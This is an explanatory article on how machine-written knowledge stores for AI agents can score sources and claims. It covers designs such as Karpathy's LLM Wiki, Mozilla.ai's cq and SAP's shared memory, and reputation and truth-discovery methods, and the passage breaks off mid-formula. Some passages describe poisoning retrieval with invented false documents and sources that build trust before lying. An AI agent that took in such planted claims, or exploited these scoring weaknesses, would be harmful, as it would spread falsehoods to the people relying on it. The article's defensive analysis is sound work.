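# Source reputation, corroboration and freshness as trust signals in machine-written knowledge stores

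## What is a machine-written knowledge store, and what are trust signals for?

A machine-written knowledge store is a lasting collection of claims that AI systems write to and later read from. It may be a wiki, an agent's memory files or a company's database of programming advice. An agent here is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Most agents keep nothing from one session to the next, but a store lets them look up what another agent has recorded instead of working it out again. They seldom repeat the original observation, and the claims they find may come from documents, people, tools and other agents of very different reliability.

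Trust signals are information about a claim's origin and history that helps determine how much a store or its reader should rely on the claim. Whether a store should also keep a running score for each source depends on how claims enter the store and what happens to them there.

### Three stores

*LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a store for one person or a small team. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, posted the design in April as an idea to paste into a coding agent, with no software attached. The store has three layers. The first is a folder of raw sources, such as articles, papers and data files, which the model reads but never changes. The second is a wiki of linked pages that the model writes and maintains from those sources. The third is a file called the schema, which sets out how the model should structure the pages and handle new sources. When a source arrives, the model reads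 it, writes a summary page and revises the existing pages it affects, perhaps 10 to 15. To answer a question, the model reads the wiki, and it can save a good answer as a new page. From time to time the owner asks the model to "lint" the wiki, a programming term for checking automatically for faults. The model then looks for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have superseded, and pages that no other page links to.

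At least one organisation, Dark Matter Labs, runs a version of Karpathy's pattern, which it adopted after a conventional database application had failed. xCO and Gurden (2026) describe the change in *How our shape of collaboration is evolving with LLMs*. They write that language models had made summaries and notes easy to produce, but had not made it easier to know where a claim comes from or who vouches for it.

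Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source AI tools, designed its store, cq, for many unrelated agents. The launch post, *cq*, compares it to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Its entries are short "knowledge units", each with a summary of what happened, an explanation and a recommended action. An agent queries the store before unfamiliar work, proposes a unit when it learns something new, confirms units that proved right and flags those that proved wrong. Under the published format, *Schema*, a unit starts with a confidence of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, gains 0.1 with each confirmation and loses 0.15 with each flag. New units can stay on the contributor's machine, but a human reviewer must approve them before they enter a team's shared store. Mozilla.ai also plans a public commons, but only its own staff could add units there when it launched the hosted service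 announced in *cq exchange*.

The third store is a memory shared by selected teams at the software firm SAP. Dhanyamraju and Raghav (2026) describe it in *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents*, a preprint about their own system. A developer's coding assistant keeps local notes on the project. When the assistant finishes a task, a script compares the notes with an earlier copy and prompts the developer for permission to send the changes to a server. There a language model rewrites them as question-and-answer "memories", or discards them if they hold nothing reusable. Further checks screen for leaked passwords, unsafe code, personal data and duplicates. By 22 July 2026 the server had processed 900 contributions, of which 483 produced a total of 1,144 memories and 417 produced none. Dhanyamraju and Raghav had not yet measured whether the memories help anyone write better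 code.

### How a store differs from a search index

Karpathy contrasts his wiki with the usual way of giving a language model documents, in which a search index finds relevant passages when the user asks a question and the model composes an answer from them. Karpathy's objection is that nothing accumulates, but this also keeps mistakes from accumulating. If the model misreads a passage, the mistake affects only that answer, because the next question starts again from the document's own words. When the model makes the same mistake while updating a wiki, it saves the mistake to a page, where every later reader sees it as an established statement and the model consults it when writing further pages.

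Since one source can affect 10 to 15 pages, one misreading can introduce the same error on several pages at once. A search for contradictions among those pages will not find the error, because they agree. A commenter on Karpathy's note described a slower version of this problem, in which hallucinations (statements that the model invents) could become "ground truth" over many rewrites. The commenter offered no measurements, but this could happen whenever a model sometimes makes mistakes and later reads its own output from the store.

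Some stores make the damage easier to undo than others. Karpathy's keeps the raw sources untouched, so a model or a person can go back and compare. A cq unit, by contrast, has no field for excerpts from the original evidence or for a pointer to the session that produced it, according to *cq*, an outside review of one version of the code, published on the website of Commonplace, another knowledge-base project.

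### One claim from source to reader

In an example from Mozilla.ai's *Quickstart* guide, a developer tells a coding agent that GitHub's GraphQL API, which programs use to request data from the code-hosting site, always returns HTTP 200, even for errors. HTTP 200 is the code for success, so a program that checks only the code will miss the error. The developer asks the agent to verify the claim and propose it as a knowledge unit.

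The developer is the *source*, the person or thing a claim comes from. A source can also be a website, a tool or another agent. The agent is the *writer*, the model that turns what the source said into an *entry*. It writes the summary, explanation and advice, and picks the tags others will use to find them. The store saves the entry with a confidence of 0.5. Some weeks later, a different agent, the *reader*, has to call the same interface. It queries the store under the tag "github" and bases its error handling on the entry.

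If the entry is wrong, the developer may have generalised from a single failed call, or may have said "for the errors I saw" and the agent wrote "always". Both mistakes produce the same false entry, so a store that attributes every false entry to its source will sometimes attribute the agent's mistake to the developer. SAP's system has two writers, the assistant that took the notes and the model that then rewrote them on the server. Dhanyamraju and Raghav point out that the rewriting model did not solve the original problem or observe all its constraints.

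Trust signals can affect how a claim is treated at four points: when the store decides whether to admit it, when it conflicts with another entry, when the store ranks search results, and when the reader sees it.

At admission, a store can refuse a claim or hold it for review. SAP's security check let no unsafe memory through unaltered in 168 test runs, three passes over 56 invented cases. Its developers acknowledge that they wrote the cases themselves. The cases tested for security and privacy problems, with no separate test of whether a memory was faithful to its evidence. Wilson (2026) concedes in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, the draft proposal for cq, that human reviewers can judge whether a unit looks correct but cannot reproduce the conditions in which the agent observed it. Mozilla.ai's post *First Line of Defense for cq* adds that a developer close to a deadline may approve units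 without real scrutiny. Admission checks therefore work best on problems visible in the text, such as a leaked password, whereas a reviewer could not tell from the text whether the GitHub claim was true.

A new claim can conflict with an entry already in the store. Karpathy's design has the model note contradictions but gives no rule for settling them. Another commenter on his page described a stricter arrangement, in which mild contradictions stay in the wiki with a label, but a hard one stops the wiki from taking in anything more until the owner resolves it by hand. That suits a private wiki with an attentive owner. A store that takes in claims from hundreds of agents needs a rule for choosing between conflicting claims, and each source's record and the date of each observation are obvious things to base the rule on.

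Ranking determines which entries a reader sees. The Commonplace review found that cq multiplies each unit's relevance to the query by its confidence. A unit with relevance 0.8 and confidence 0.5 scores 0.40, so it ranks below a less relevant unit with relevance 0.6 and confidence 0.9, which scores 0.54. A query returns five units unless the agent asks for more, so when many units cover the same subject, low confidence can hide a unit almost as completely as deleting it would.

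SAP shows the reading agent each memory with a trust score from 0 to 10, but hides the contributor's identifier and team, which it treats as administrative data. The score gives up to 2 points for a working example, 1 for caveats, 1 for recency, 4 for votes by agents and 2 for votes by people. The two vote components start at half their maximum, so a fresh memory with an example and a caveat scores 7.0 before anyone has tried its advice. By the published formula, ten unanimous downvotes from agents would lower it only to 6.0. This damping stops a few early votes from swinging the score, but it also slows the correction of a wrong memory. Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that an incorrect memory that arouses no suspicion can reach readers until enough negative feedback has built up. They have not calibrated the score against results, so a reader cannot convert a 7 into a probability that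 the memory is correct.

### Reputation, corroboration, freshness and provenance

*Reputation* is an estimate of a source's reliability based on its past claims. In Wilson's proposal, an agent gains reputation when other agents independently confirm that its contribution solved their problem. Under Mozilla.ai's *Architecture* document, however, a contributor's good record does not reduce the review that a new unit gets.

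*Corroboration* is the support a claim gains from other sources that found it independently. *Architecture* holds that three agents from three independent organisations should outweigh 800 agents from two. But the published format records only the number of confirmations, not which organisations they came from.

*Freshness* is how likely a claim is to still be true, given when somebody last observed it and how fast such facts change. Age alone is not enough to judge this, because a software version number may be out of date within a month while the year of a treaty stays correct. In Wilson's sample unit, confidence begins to decay after 90 days without a new confirmation. SAP's score gives a full point for recency during the first 30 days, then reduces it steadily to zero at two years. Both rules are based on elapsed time, and SAP's uses the same schedule for every kind of fact.

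*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from and how it reached the store. It can include the original document, who contributed the claim, and who approved the entry and when. The other signals depend on provenance, though it does not itself measure reliability. Without a record of who said what, it is impossible to credit or blame the right source, or to tell two separate discoveries from one discovery and its copy.

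### Trust in a source and belief in a claim

These signals inform judgments that are easy to confuse. Trust in a source is an expectation about its claims in general. Belief in a claim concerns one statement, so we can doubt an improbable statement from a reliable source and accept an unreliable source's statement that Paris is in France. A channel label records how a claim arrived. For example, cq labels each unit with its creator and the tier that holds it ("local", "private" or "public"). Such a label becomes evidence about truth only once somebody knows how often claims from that channel turn out to be true.

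By this division, none of the three stores yet scores its sources. Karpathy's design has no scores. SAP scores each memory without using the contributor's record. cq assigns confidence to each unit, and the Commonplace review found that its more ambitious trust features were mostly still planned. The working features were human review, access keys, tags, flags and a simple confidence calculation.

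Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how trust in a source and belief in a claim fit together. It is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4, one chance for it against four chances against. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader who doesn't know this interface gives the GitHub claim prior odds of 1 to 4, because most interfaces report errors with an error code. A developer then affirms the claim. If this developer affirms 80% of real quirks and 20% of imaginary ones when asked about them, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 4, a probability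 of 50%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 quirks of this kind, 20 are real and 80 are not. The developer affirms 16 of the real ones and 16 of the imaginary ones, so only half of the affirmed quirks are real, even though the developer gives the right answer 80% of the time. This happens because the claim was unlikely to begin with. If the developer had denied the quirk, the ratio would have been 20 divided by 80, or one quarter, and the odds would have dropped to 1 to 16.

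In these terms, a source's reputation is useful as an estimate of the likelihood ratio its claims deserve. The prior odds come from what the reader already knows about claims of that sort. The rule can also be used to check the scores in existing stores. If cq's confidence score were a probability, the first confirmation, which raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, would move the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The step from 0.8 to 0.9 would need a ratio of 2.25. The fifth confirmation raises the score to 1.0, or certainty, which no finite likelihood ratio can produce. The score can be used to rank search results, but a reader who treats it as the probability that the unit is true will trust a popular unit too much.

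## How can a store work out which sources are reliable?

The simplest way to estimate a source's reliability is to check some of its claims and count how many were true. In a knowledge store, the check may be a test run, a person's correction or another agent's report that the advice worked. Often nobody checks, and the store can only use the agreements and disagreements between its sources. Researchers have methods for doing this, but these can rate unreliable sources as reliable.

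### Counting confirmed and refuted claims

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a scoring rule for online marketplaces, where strangers have to decide whether to trade with one another. Applied to claims, the score is a single fraction:

score = a / (a + b)

Here a is the number of confirmed claims plus a starting count, and b is the number of refuted claims plus a starting count. Jøsang and Ismail set both starting counts to 1, so a source with seven confirmed claims and one refuted claim has a = 8 and b = 2, and scores 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The score is the average of the beta distribution, a curve that gives the method its name and shows how plausible each possible level of reliability is, given the counts. Jøsang and Ismail also include a forgetting factor, which shrinks old counts so that recent behaviour matters more.

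The starting counts, or prior, matter most for new sources. With counts of 1 and 1, a new source scores 0.5. One confirmation raises the score to 0.67, and one refutation lowers it to 0.33. With counts of 5 and 5, a new source also starts at 0.5, but the first check moves the score only to 0.55 or 0.45. If four in five claims from new websites have proved true in the past, the store can use counts of 8 and 2 to start the next new website at 0.8. The website's own record outweighs these counts as checks accumulate. A neutral start lets any source with a score below 0.5 gain by coming back under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail assume that authentication prevents this.

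Two sources can have the same score based on very different amounts of evidence. One confirmation and one refutation give 2/4, and 100 of each give 101/202, which is also 0.5. The standard deviation of the beta curve, a measure of its spread, is about 0.22 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The score alone doesn't show this difference, so a store should keep both counts.

The score also depends on the kinds of claims a source makes. In the GitHub example, only half of the quirks the developer affirmed were real, so with enough checks the developer's score would approach 0.5, even though each affirmation had a likelihood ratio of 4. The score is low because most quirks of this kind are imaginary. If the same developer, with the same skill, assessed claims of which 80% are true, 94% of the affirmed claims would hold. A reader who knows that quirks are rare and also marks the developer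 down for a score of 0.5 counts the rarity twice. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between sources that make similar kinds of claims.

### Votes in a company's coding memory

SAP's shared memory uses the same arithmetic with heavier starting counts. Dhanyamraju and Raghav calculate the vote components of their trust score with a formula known as a Bayesian average:

B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

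In this formula, v is the number of votes, R is the share of upvotes, C is the expected share before any votes, and m is the number of votes that this expectation counts for. They set C at 0.5, and m at 10 for agents' votes and 3 for people's. Since vR is the number of upvotes, B for agents' votes is (upvotes + 5) / (votes + 10), which is the beta score with starting counts of 5 and 5. For people's votes, the starting counts are 1.5 and 1.5.

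Their worked example is a recent memory with an example and a caveat, which scores 7.0 out of 10 before anyone votes. Three agents and one person then vote for it. The agents' component becomes (3 + 5) / (3 + 10), or 0.615, which is worth 2.46 of its 4 points. The person's component becomes (1 + 1.5) / (1 + 3), or 0.625, which is worth 1.25 of its 2 points. Adding the 4 points for the example, the caveat and recency gives a total of 7.71, so the four unanimous votes raised the score by 0.71.

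The server also limits each identity to one vote per memory in each channel. But votes on one memory don't affect the contributor's later ones. If a contributor's last ten memories had all proved wrong, the eleventh would still start at 7.0, like anyone else's, and readers would have to discover the fault again. Carrying the record over would turn the score into a reputation. In a store that scores colleagues rather than websites or tools, it would also create a running mark for each employee, and Dhanyamraju and Raghav insist that nobody should use feedback histories to assess staff performance.

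### Weighing the judges

So far every confirmation has counted equally, but Jøsang and Ismail's system can discount feedback according to the reputation of the person who gives it. By their formula, one positive report counts as 0.997 of a confirmation if it comes from someone who has received 1,000 good reports and no bad ones. It counts as 0.63 if the person has received five good reports and no bad ones, and 0.29 if they have received three of each. A newcomer's feedback has no effect until somebody else has vouched for the newcomer.

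EigenTrust, which Sep Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, applies the idea to a whole network. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where some users passed on fake or infected files. Each user scores every other user by subtracting the number of bad downloads from the number of good ones, treats negative scores as zero, and scales the scores so that they add up to 1. A user's standing is the sum of the scaled scores it receives, each multiplied by the giver's own standing. Since every standing depends on the others, the algorithm starts with a guess and recalculates until the numbers stop changing.

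Suppose agent A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C. B gives all its trust to A, C gives all its trust to D, and D gives all its trust to A. The standings settle at 0.45 for A, 0.36 for B, and 0.09 each for C and D. B ends with four times D's standing, even though D has all of C's trust and B has only four-fifths of A's, because A's standing is much higher than C's. The standings add up to 1 across the network, so they rank the agents but don't give the probability that any of their claims is true.

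Both systems treat somebody who behaves well as a good judge of others. This can be wrong in a knowledge store, where an agent may write careful entries from its own tests and still confirm other agents' entries without trying them. Separate scores for writing and confirming would reveal the difference, but each score would need enough checked cases.

### When nobody supplies the truth

Without checks, a store can use a majority vote, but this treats all sources as equally reliable. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) give the example of a web search for the height of Mount Everest. The most frequent answer was 29,035 feet, while Wikipedia gave 29,029, which they take as correct. Truth discovery methods estimate the sources' reliability and the true answers together, from the conflicting answers alone. A source gets a high weight if its answers seem true, and an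 answer seems true if sources with high weights give it.

This is circular, so the usual procedure starts with equal weights and repeats the calculation several times. The table shows a made-up example in which three sources answer four questions about a piece of software.

| Question | Source A | Source B | Source C | First guess | Final guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default port | 8080 | 8080 | 8000 | 8080 | 8080 |
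| Timeout | 30 s | 30 s | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| Largest upload | 10 MB | 25 MB | 10 MB | 10 MB | 10 MB |
| Requests per minute | 100 | 60 | 120 | three-way tie | 100 |

The first vote produces a winning answer to three questions and a three-way tie on the last. The procedure then gives each source one point for each answer that matches a winner and a third of a point for its answer to the tied question. A scores 3.33 out of 4, or 0.83, while B scores 0.58 and C scores 0.33. The second vote weights each source's answers by these scores, so A's answer of 100 requests beats B's 60 and C's 120 on the last question. The other winning answers don't change. Rescoring the sources gives A 1.00, B 0.50 and C 0.25. A third vote returns the same answers, so the procedure stops.

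A's perfect score doesn't mean that A is always right, because A's own votes helped choose the answers that the procedure then used to score A. The procedure produces scores and answers that are consistent with each other, but other combinations may be consistent too.

An example in the survey by Li and colleagues shows, perhaps unintentionally, that sources' answers alone can't always establish which source is reliable. Three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. Sources 1 and 3 list Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace and only Source 2 lists Hawaii, but the survey's table shows truth discovery arriving at Hawaii. Sources 2 and 3 agree on three politicians. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on George Washington (Virginia) and with Source 3 on Obama, and all three differ on Gandhi. This pattern stays the same if Sources 2 and 3 are swapped, so a procedure could just as consistently settle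 on Source 3 as the reliable one and conclude that Obama was born in Kenya and Washington in Maryland. Settling on Source 2 instead requires outside information, such as a higher starting weight for that source.

### When most sources share an error

Now suppose that in the software example B and C both relied on an old manual. They agree on an outdated port, timeout and upload limit, while A has the current values, and all three agree on the number of requests per minute. Each outdated answer wins the first vote two to one. The store then scores each source against the winning answers, which gives A 0.25 and B and C 1.00 each. In the second vote the outdated answers win by 2.00 to 0.25, or eight to one. Reweighting has widened the margin for the same wrong answers and given the only accurate source the lowest weight. More questions with the same pattern would not help, because A would be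 outvoted on those too.

A few outside checks can reverse this. Suppose somebody tests the port and the timeout on the running software and finds that A is right and B and C are wrong both times. Under the beta rule, with starting counts of 1, A then scores 0.75 and B and C score 0.25 each. On the upload limit, which nobody has tested, A now outweighs the other two together by 0.75 to 0.50. After only one check, A's 0.67 would have tied with the combined scores of B and C, at 0.33 each. If ten sources repeated the old manual, two checks would not be enough unless the store also recognised that the ten were copies, which requires other methods.

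The weight given to agreement also depends on what the method assumes about mistakes. A common assumption is that a source gives the true answer with probability A and otherwise picks at random from n false ones. Each source that supports an answer then multiplies that answer's odds against any other by nA / (1 − A). With an accuracy of 0.6 and ten possible false answers, that factor is 15. If four such sources give one answer and two give another, the first has a 99.5% probability of being true. But if there is only one likely wrong answer, such as the one in an outdated manual, n is 1, the factor falls to 1.5, and the same four-to-two split gives 69%.

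### Separating the source's errors from the writer's

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene applied a version of the reweighting loop to doctors' assessments of the same patients, with no record of the correct answers. Their method estimates how often each doctor records each answer for each true condition, which gives the likelihood ratios directly. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu introduced in 2007, applied a similar loop to websites. It scored each site by the average confidence in its facts, and raised its confidence in a fact according to the scores of the sites that stated it.

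Both methods start from a record of which source made which claim, and that record contains errors when software extracts the claims from ordinary text. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem at Google, where 16 extraction programs had collected 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion web pages. Each statement linked a subject, a property and a value, such as Barack Obama, nationality, USA. The team had already found that extraction errors were far more common than false statements on the pages. A method that doesn't separate the two kinds of error would distrust accurate websites because a program had misread them.

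Their example has eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors make so many mistakes that they output "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A vote that counts each combination of page and extractor as a separate source is therefore tied.

Knowledge-Based Trust breaks the tie by first estimating what each page states. It uses two figures for each extractor, the probability that it finds a statement that is on the page and the probability that it reports one that isn't. The best extractor in the example has 0.99 and 0.01, so it is 99 times as likely to report a statement when it is on the page as when it isn't. For a poor extractor, with 0.33 and 0.22, the ratio is only 1.5. When a good extractor doesn't report a statement, that is evidence that the page doesn't contain it, since the extractor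 would probably have found it. On the sixth page, only the poor extractor reads "USA". Because the better ones don't, the odds are roughly 12,000 to 1 that the page contains no such statement.

The method then estimates which value is true, given what the pages state. Once the misreadings are removed, four pages state "USA" and two state another value, so under the assumptions above "USA" has a probability of 99.5%. The third step scores each page by the average probability that its statements are true, giving less weight to statements that may be misreadings. It also scores the extractors, and then the cycle repeats. Dong and colleagues assume the extractors' quality in the worked example, but the full method estimates it from the data.

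A language model that writes entries for a store does the same job as an extractor, so the store likewise needs to separate the model's errors from the source's. Suppose a website is right 90% of the time and the agent that reads it records it faithfully 90% of the time. About 81% of the resulting entries will be true. The figure would be the same if the website were right 81% of the time and the agent made no errors. The store can't tell these cases apart by looking only at the entries, and a reputation score would count the whole 19% against the website.

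A store can separate a writer's errors from a website's when several writers read the same website. The likely cause is the writer if only one of them produces errors, and the website if they all do. A store with a single writer can have a second model read a sample of the originals and compare the results, if someone has kept the originals, as Karpathy's design does. The second model has to make different mistakes from the first. Dong and colleagues' calculation assumes that extractors err independently, which is doubtful for two copies of the same language model.

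In Dong and colleagues' tests on invented data, where they knew the truth, separating the page's errors from the extractor's always beat the older approach that lumps them together. On the real web data, the results were mixed. Separation reduced the average squared difference between a statement's predicted probability and its true-or-false label from 0.131 to 0.105, but it was slightly worse at ranking true statements above false ones and could score fewer statements.

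Starting with known facts produced a larger gain. Setting the initial scores by comparing statements with Freebase, a large public database, reduced the error to 0.063 for the older approach and 0.054 with separation. Freebase also supplied most of the labels used to judge what was true, so the overlap may exaggerate this improvement. Still, the result fits the software example, in which a few checked answers helped more than further rounds of voting.

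About 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five statements, too few to estimate a page's accuracy. The researchers therefore pooled each such page with others on the same website, first by type of fact and then across the whole site if necessary. A store could similarly base a new contributor's initial score on the record of the contributor's team. This would be more informed than starting at 0.5, though careless colleagues would lower a careful newcomer's score.

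Dong and colleagues manually checked 100 random websites that had scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. A site's accuracy evidently differs from its popularity. Only 20 of those 85 sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The manual check also found that 12 of the 100 websites owed their high scores to trivial facts, such as that a film on a Hindi film site is in Hindi. Another weakness was that the method could not detect websites that copied from others.

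### Spreading a little feedback across many documents

Recent work has brought these ideas to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from documents found by a search index. Li and Chen (2026) describe one such system, TrustPropRAG, in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The system scores documents, and uses their sources only as one kind of connection between them. It is designed to get as much as possible from a few human judgements, since people will never check most of a large collection.

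The system links the documents in a graph. A small language model compares pairs of documents and labels them as supporting, contradicting or unrelated, and documents from the same source count as supporting each other. The system then chooses trust scores between 0 and 1 that minimize a total penalty. For two supporting documents, the penalty is the squared difference between their scores. For two contradicting documents, it is (score 1 + score 2 − 1)², which is zero when the scores add up to 1, so high trust in one goes with low trust in the other. If a person has marked a document, there is also a penalty when its score strays from a target, which is near 1 for a good mark and near 0 for a bad one.

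Suppose a graph links three documents, where the first supports the second and the second contradicts the third. Scores of 1, 1 and 0 give no penalty, but neither do scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the graph alone doesn't establish which side is right. One positive judgement on the first document determines all three scores. If somebody then wrongly marks the third document as reliable too, and all the links have equal weight, the scores become 0.75, 0.50 and 0.75. The second document is then at the midpoint, and the third, which is false, is above it. Links from the third document to correctly marked documents that contradict it would lower its score again.

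Li and Chen tested their own system, TrustPropRAG, on 300 questions from each of three standard collections. For half of the questions, they added invented documents that supported a false answer. Without trust scores, between 38% and 57% of the top five documents were factual, depending on the collection and search method. With TrustPropRAG, the share was between 77% and 96%. It also gave more correct answers than the best rival in every comparison, by 3 to 11 percentage points. But TrustPropRAG had feedback that the rivals lacked, in the form of labels for 30% of the documents.

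A fairer comparison is with a version that used the same labels without spreading them. It promoted documents labelled good and excluded those labelled bad. The results below are for two of the collections, with one language model writing the answers.

| Method | Correct answers | Factual documents in top five |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 31% | 51% |
| Labels used directly | 36% | 62% |
| Labels spread through text comparisons only | 44% | 79% |
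| Labels spread through text comparisons and shared sources | 49% | 92% |

Spreading the labels clearly helped in this test, but the last row should be read with caution. These two collections had no information about sources, so Li and Chen made up source groups and put factual and false documents in separate ones. One correct label therefore revealed whether every document in its group was factual. Real sources are usually right about some things and wrong about others, so the third row, which doesn't use the invented groups, is the better guide to what a store might gain.

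Li and Chen also simulated the human feedback. They gave sampled documents the correct label and, in a separate test, made some labels wrong. Even with 40% of labels wrong, the system answered more questions correctly than it did without feedback. Most of the benefit came from labelling the first 10% of documents, which is encouraging for a store with few reviewers. But the errors were random, whereas a team that believes the same false claim would make the same errors.

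### Scoring sources by the answers they help to produce

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes dRAG, a system that scores sources by how their documents affect a language model's answers. dRAG sends each question to several independently owned collections, gives the model the best documents, and estimates how much each one influenced the answer. It adds that amount to the score of the document's source if the answer is correct and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. Later searches rank documents by both relevance and their source's score. A separate usefulness score falls when the model answers without relying on the documents, so that sources aren't blamed for answers they did not shape. The scores are secured on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, which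 protects them from tampering but does not correct mistaken scores.

Adding and subtracting points can rank a busy source above a more accurate one. Suppose every document has an influence of 1. A source with 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones gains 20 points, while a source with 10 correct answers and none wrong gains only 10. The beta rule avoids this problem. With starting counts of 1, it would score the first source 0.60 and the second 0.92.

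Lu and colleagues also tested their own system, using six simulated sources. In one setup, all six held overlapping documents, and the team replaced between 0% and 100% of the important words in each source with random ones. The clean source's share of the documents used rose from about 40% to over 80%. After 500 questions, the system's accuracy was 6 to 19 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary system searching the same corrupted material. This was a favourable test, because random words are much easier to recognise as errors than plausible falsehoods.

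In the other setup, each source held different documents, some of them polluted, and the gain shrank to between 1 and 3 points. The most reliable source often had nothing relevant to the question, and its high score could push its irrelevant documents above useful ones from other sources. This setup is closer to a real knowledge store, where a website, a developer and a testing tool mostly cover different things, and the only source for a claim may have a poor or very short record.

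## Should trust fall faster than it rises?

The beta score gives confirmations and refutations equal weight. Many designers prefer asymmetric updating, in which a refuted claim lowers a source's score more than a confirmed claim raises it. The penalty ratio, which is the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain, is 1.5 for cq's knowledge units, 3 in other systems, and 999 in one case. Some designers justify the asymmetry by what an error reveals about a source, some by the need to deter liars, and some by the harm that false claims do, and these arguments support different rules.

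### What one error reveals

Suppose a store has careful sources, which err in 1% of their claims, and careless ones, which err in 20%. A careless source's claim is 20 times as likely to be refuted as a careful source's, but a careful source's claim is only about 1.24 times as likely to be confirmed (99% against 80%). Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios, and 1.24 to the 14th power is about 20, so one refutation cancels about 14 confirmations. A reader who starts at even odds will be about 95% sure that a source is careful after 14 confirmed claims, and will be back at about 50% if the next claim is refuted.

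This calculation includes no extra penalty for false claims. Trust falls faster than it rises because careful and careless sources both make many true claims, but careful sources rarely make false ones.

The beta score behaves in a similar way. A source with a = 19 and b = 1 scores 0.95. A confirmation raises the score by 0.002, to 0.952, and a refutation lowers it by 0.045, to 0.905. The fall is 19 times as large as the rise, which is the ratio of a to b, and after a refutation the source needs 19 confirmations to regain 0.95. Adding a penalty ratio because errors are informative therefore counts that information twice.

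Trust should instead rise faster than it falls where most claims are false, as may happen with rumours or guesses about the cause of a rare fault. If better sources err in 80% of their claims and worse ones in 99%, better sources are right 20 times as often, but worse sources are wrong only 1.24 times as often. One confirmed claim should then raise trust in a source about as much as 14 refuted claims lower it.

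In the GitHub example, trust should rise faster than it falls. Only half of the quirks that the skilled developer affirmed were real, but a developer who affirmed quirks at random would be right just 20% of the time, because only 20% of such quirks are real. A confirmed quirk therefore favours the skilled developer by 50 to 20, or 2.5, and a refuted one favours the guesser by 80 to 50, or 1.6, so one confirmation offsets about two refutations. The evidential argument supports calculating likelihood ratios separately for each kind of claim in a store, rather than applying a single penalty ratio to all of them.

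### Spending a good record

These calculations assume that a source's reliability stays the same. A source breaks that assumption if it deliberately earns trust with true claims so that its later lies will be believed. After 200 true claims, its beta score, with both counts starting at 1, is 201/202, or 0.995. It would have to tell 200 lies before the score fell to 0.5. A store that accepted claims from any source scoring at least 0.7 would accept 86 of those lies.

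A moving average reacts faster. Each refutation removes a fixed share of the score, and each confirmation closes a fixed share of the gap between the score and 1. *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2025) uses typical rates of 30% for losses and 10% for gains in a model of organisations that both cooperate and compete. At those rates, a score near 1 falls to 0.70 after one refutation and 0.49 after two. The source then needs 16 confirmations to regain 0.9. The table compares this rule with three symmetric ones for a source that starts with 200 true claims.

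| Rule | Lies until the score is 0.5 or less | True claims then needed to regain 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score, starting counts of 1 | 200 | 1,608 |
| Moving average, 10% loss and 10% gain | 7 | 16 |
| Moving average, 30% loss and 30% gain | 2 | 5 |
| Moving average, 30% loss and 10% gain | 2 | 16 |

The symmetric 30% rule detects the betrayal as quickly as the asymmetric one because the speed comes from giving recent claims more weight. Asymmetry only makes trust recover more slowly.

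Bayes' rule can also produce a fast fall if the store assumes that sources can change. Suppose that an honest source errs in 1% of its claims, that each claim carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that a liar has just taken the source over, and that all of a liar's claims are false. After 200 true claims, one refutation puts the odds of a takeover at about 1 to 10, because honest errors are ten times as common as takeovers. A second refutation multiplies the odds by 100, to about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%, again with no added penalty. This reasoning gives less support to slow recovery, since somebody may have repaired the source or returned it to its owner.

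The argument for slow recovery is that it deters lying. If a source needs 16 true claims to regain the trust it lost by telling two lies, it has a reason not to lie if it wants to be believed. But penalties will not change the behavior of a website whose owner has never heard of the store, or of a faulty testing tool. For such sources, a fast fall in trust only limits the damage. The penalty may also be small for a deliberate liar, because 16 true claims are easy to produce if the store gives credit for trivial ones.

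Deterrence also depends on how often the store checks claims. If it checks one in ten, a source will tell 20 lies on average before two are refuted. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, found a related problem when he simulated his design on synthetic data. Participants could stake reputation on a criticism of a paper, but the system rarely settled whether the criticism was right, because the evidence was seldom available.

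### Steeper penalties

Some designers have gone much further than 3 to 1, mainly to stop on-off attacks, in which a source repeatedly builds trust and spends it. Kang and Wu (2014), in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, dealt with video networks where users pass pieces of a film to one another and some send corrupted pieces. They point out that a user who sends one corrupted piece after every two clean ones can keep a beta score above 0.5 indefinitely. Their alternative is:

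trust = e^(−ρ × corrupted pieces) × clean pieces / (clean pieces + η)

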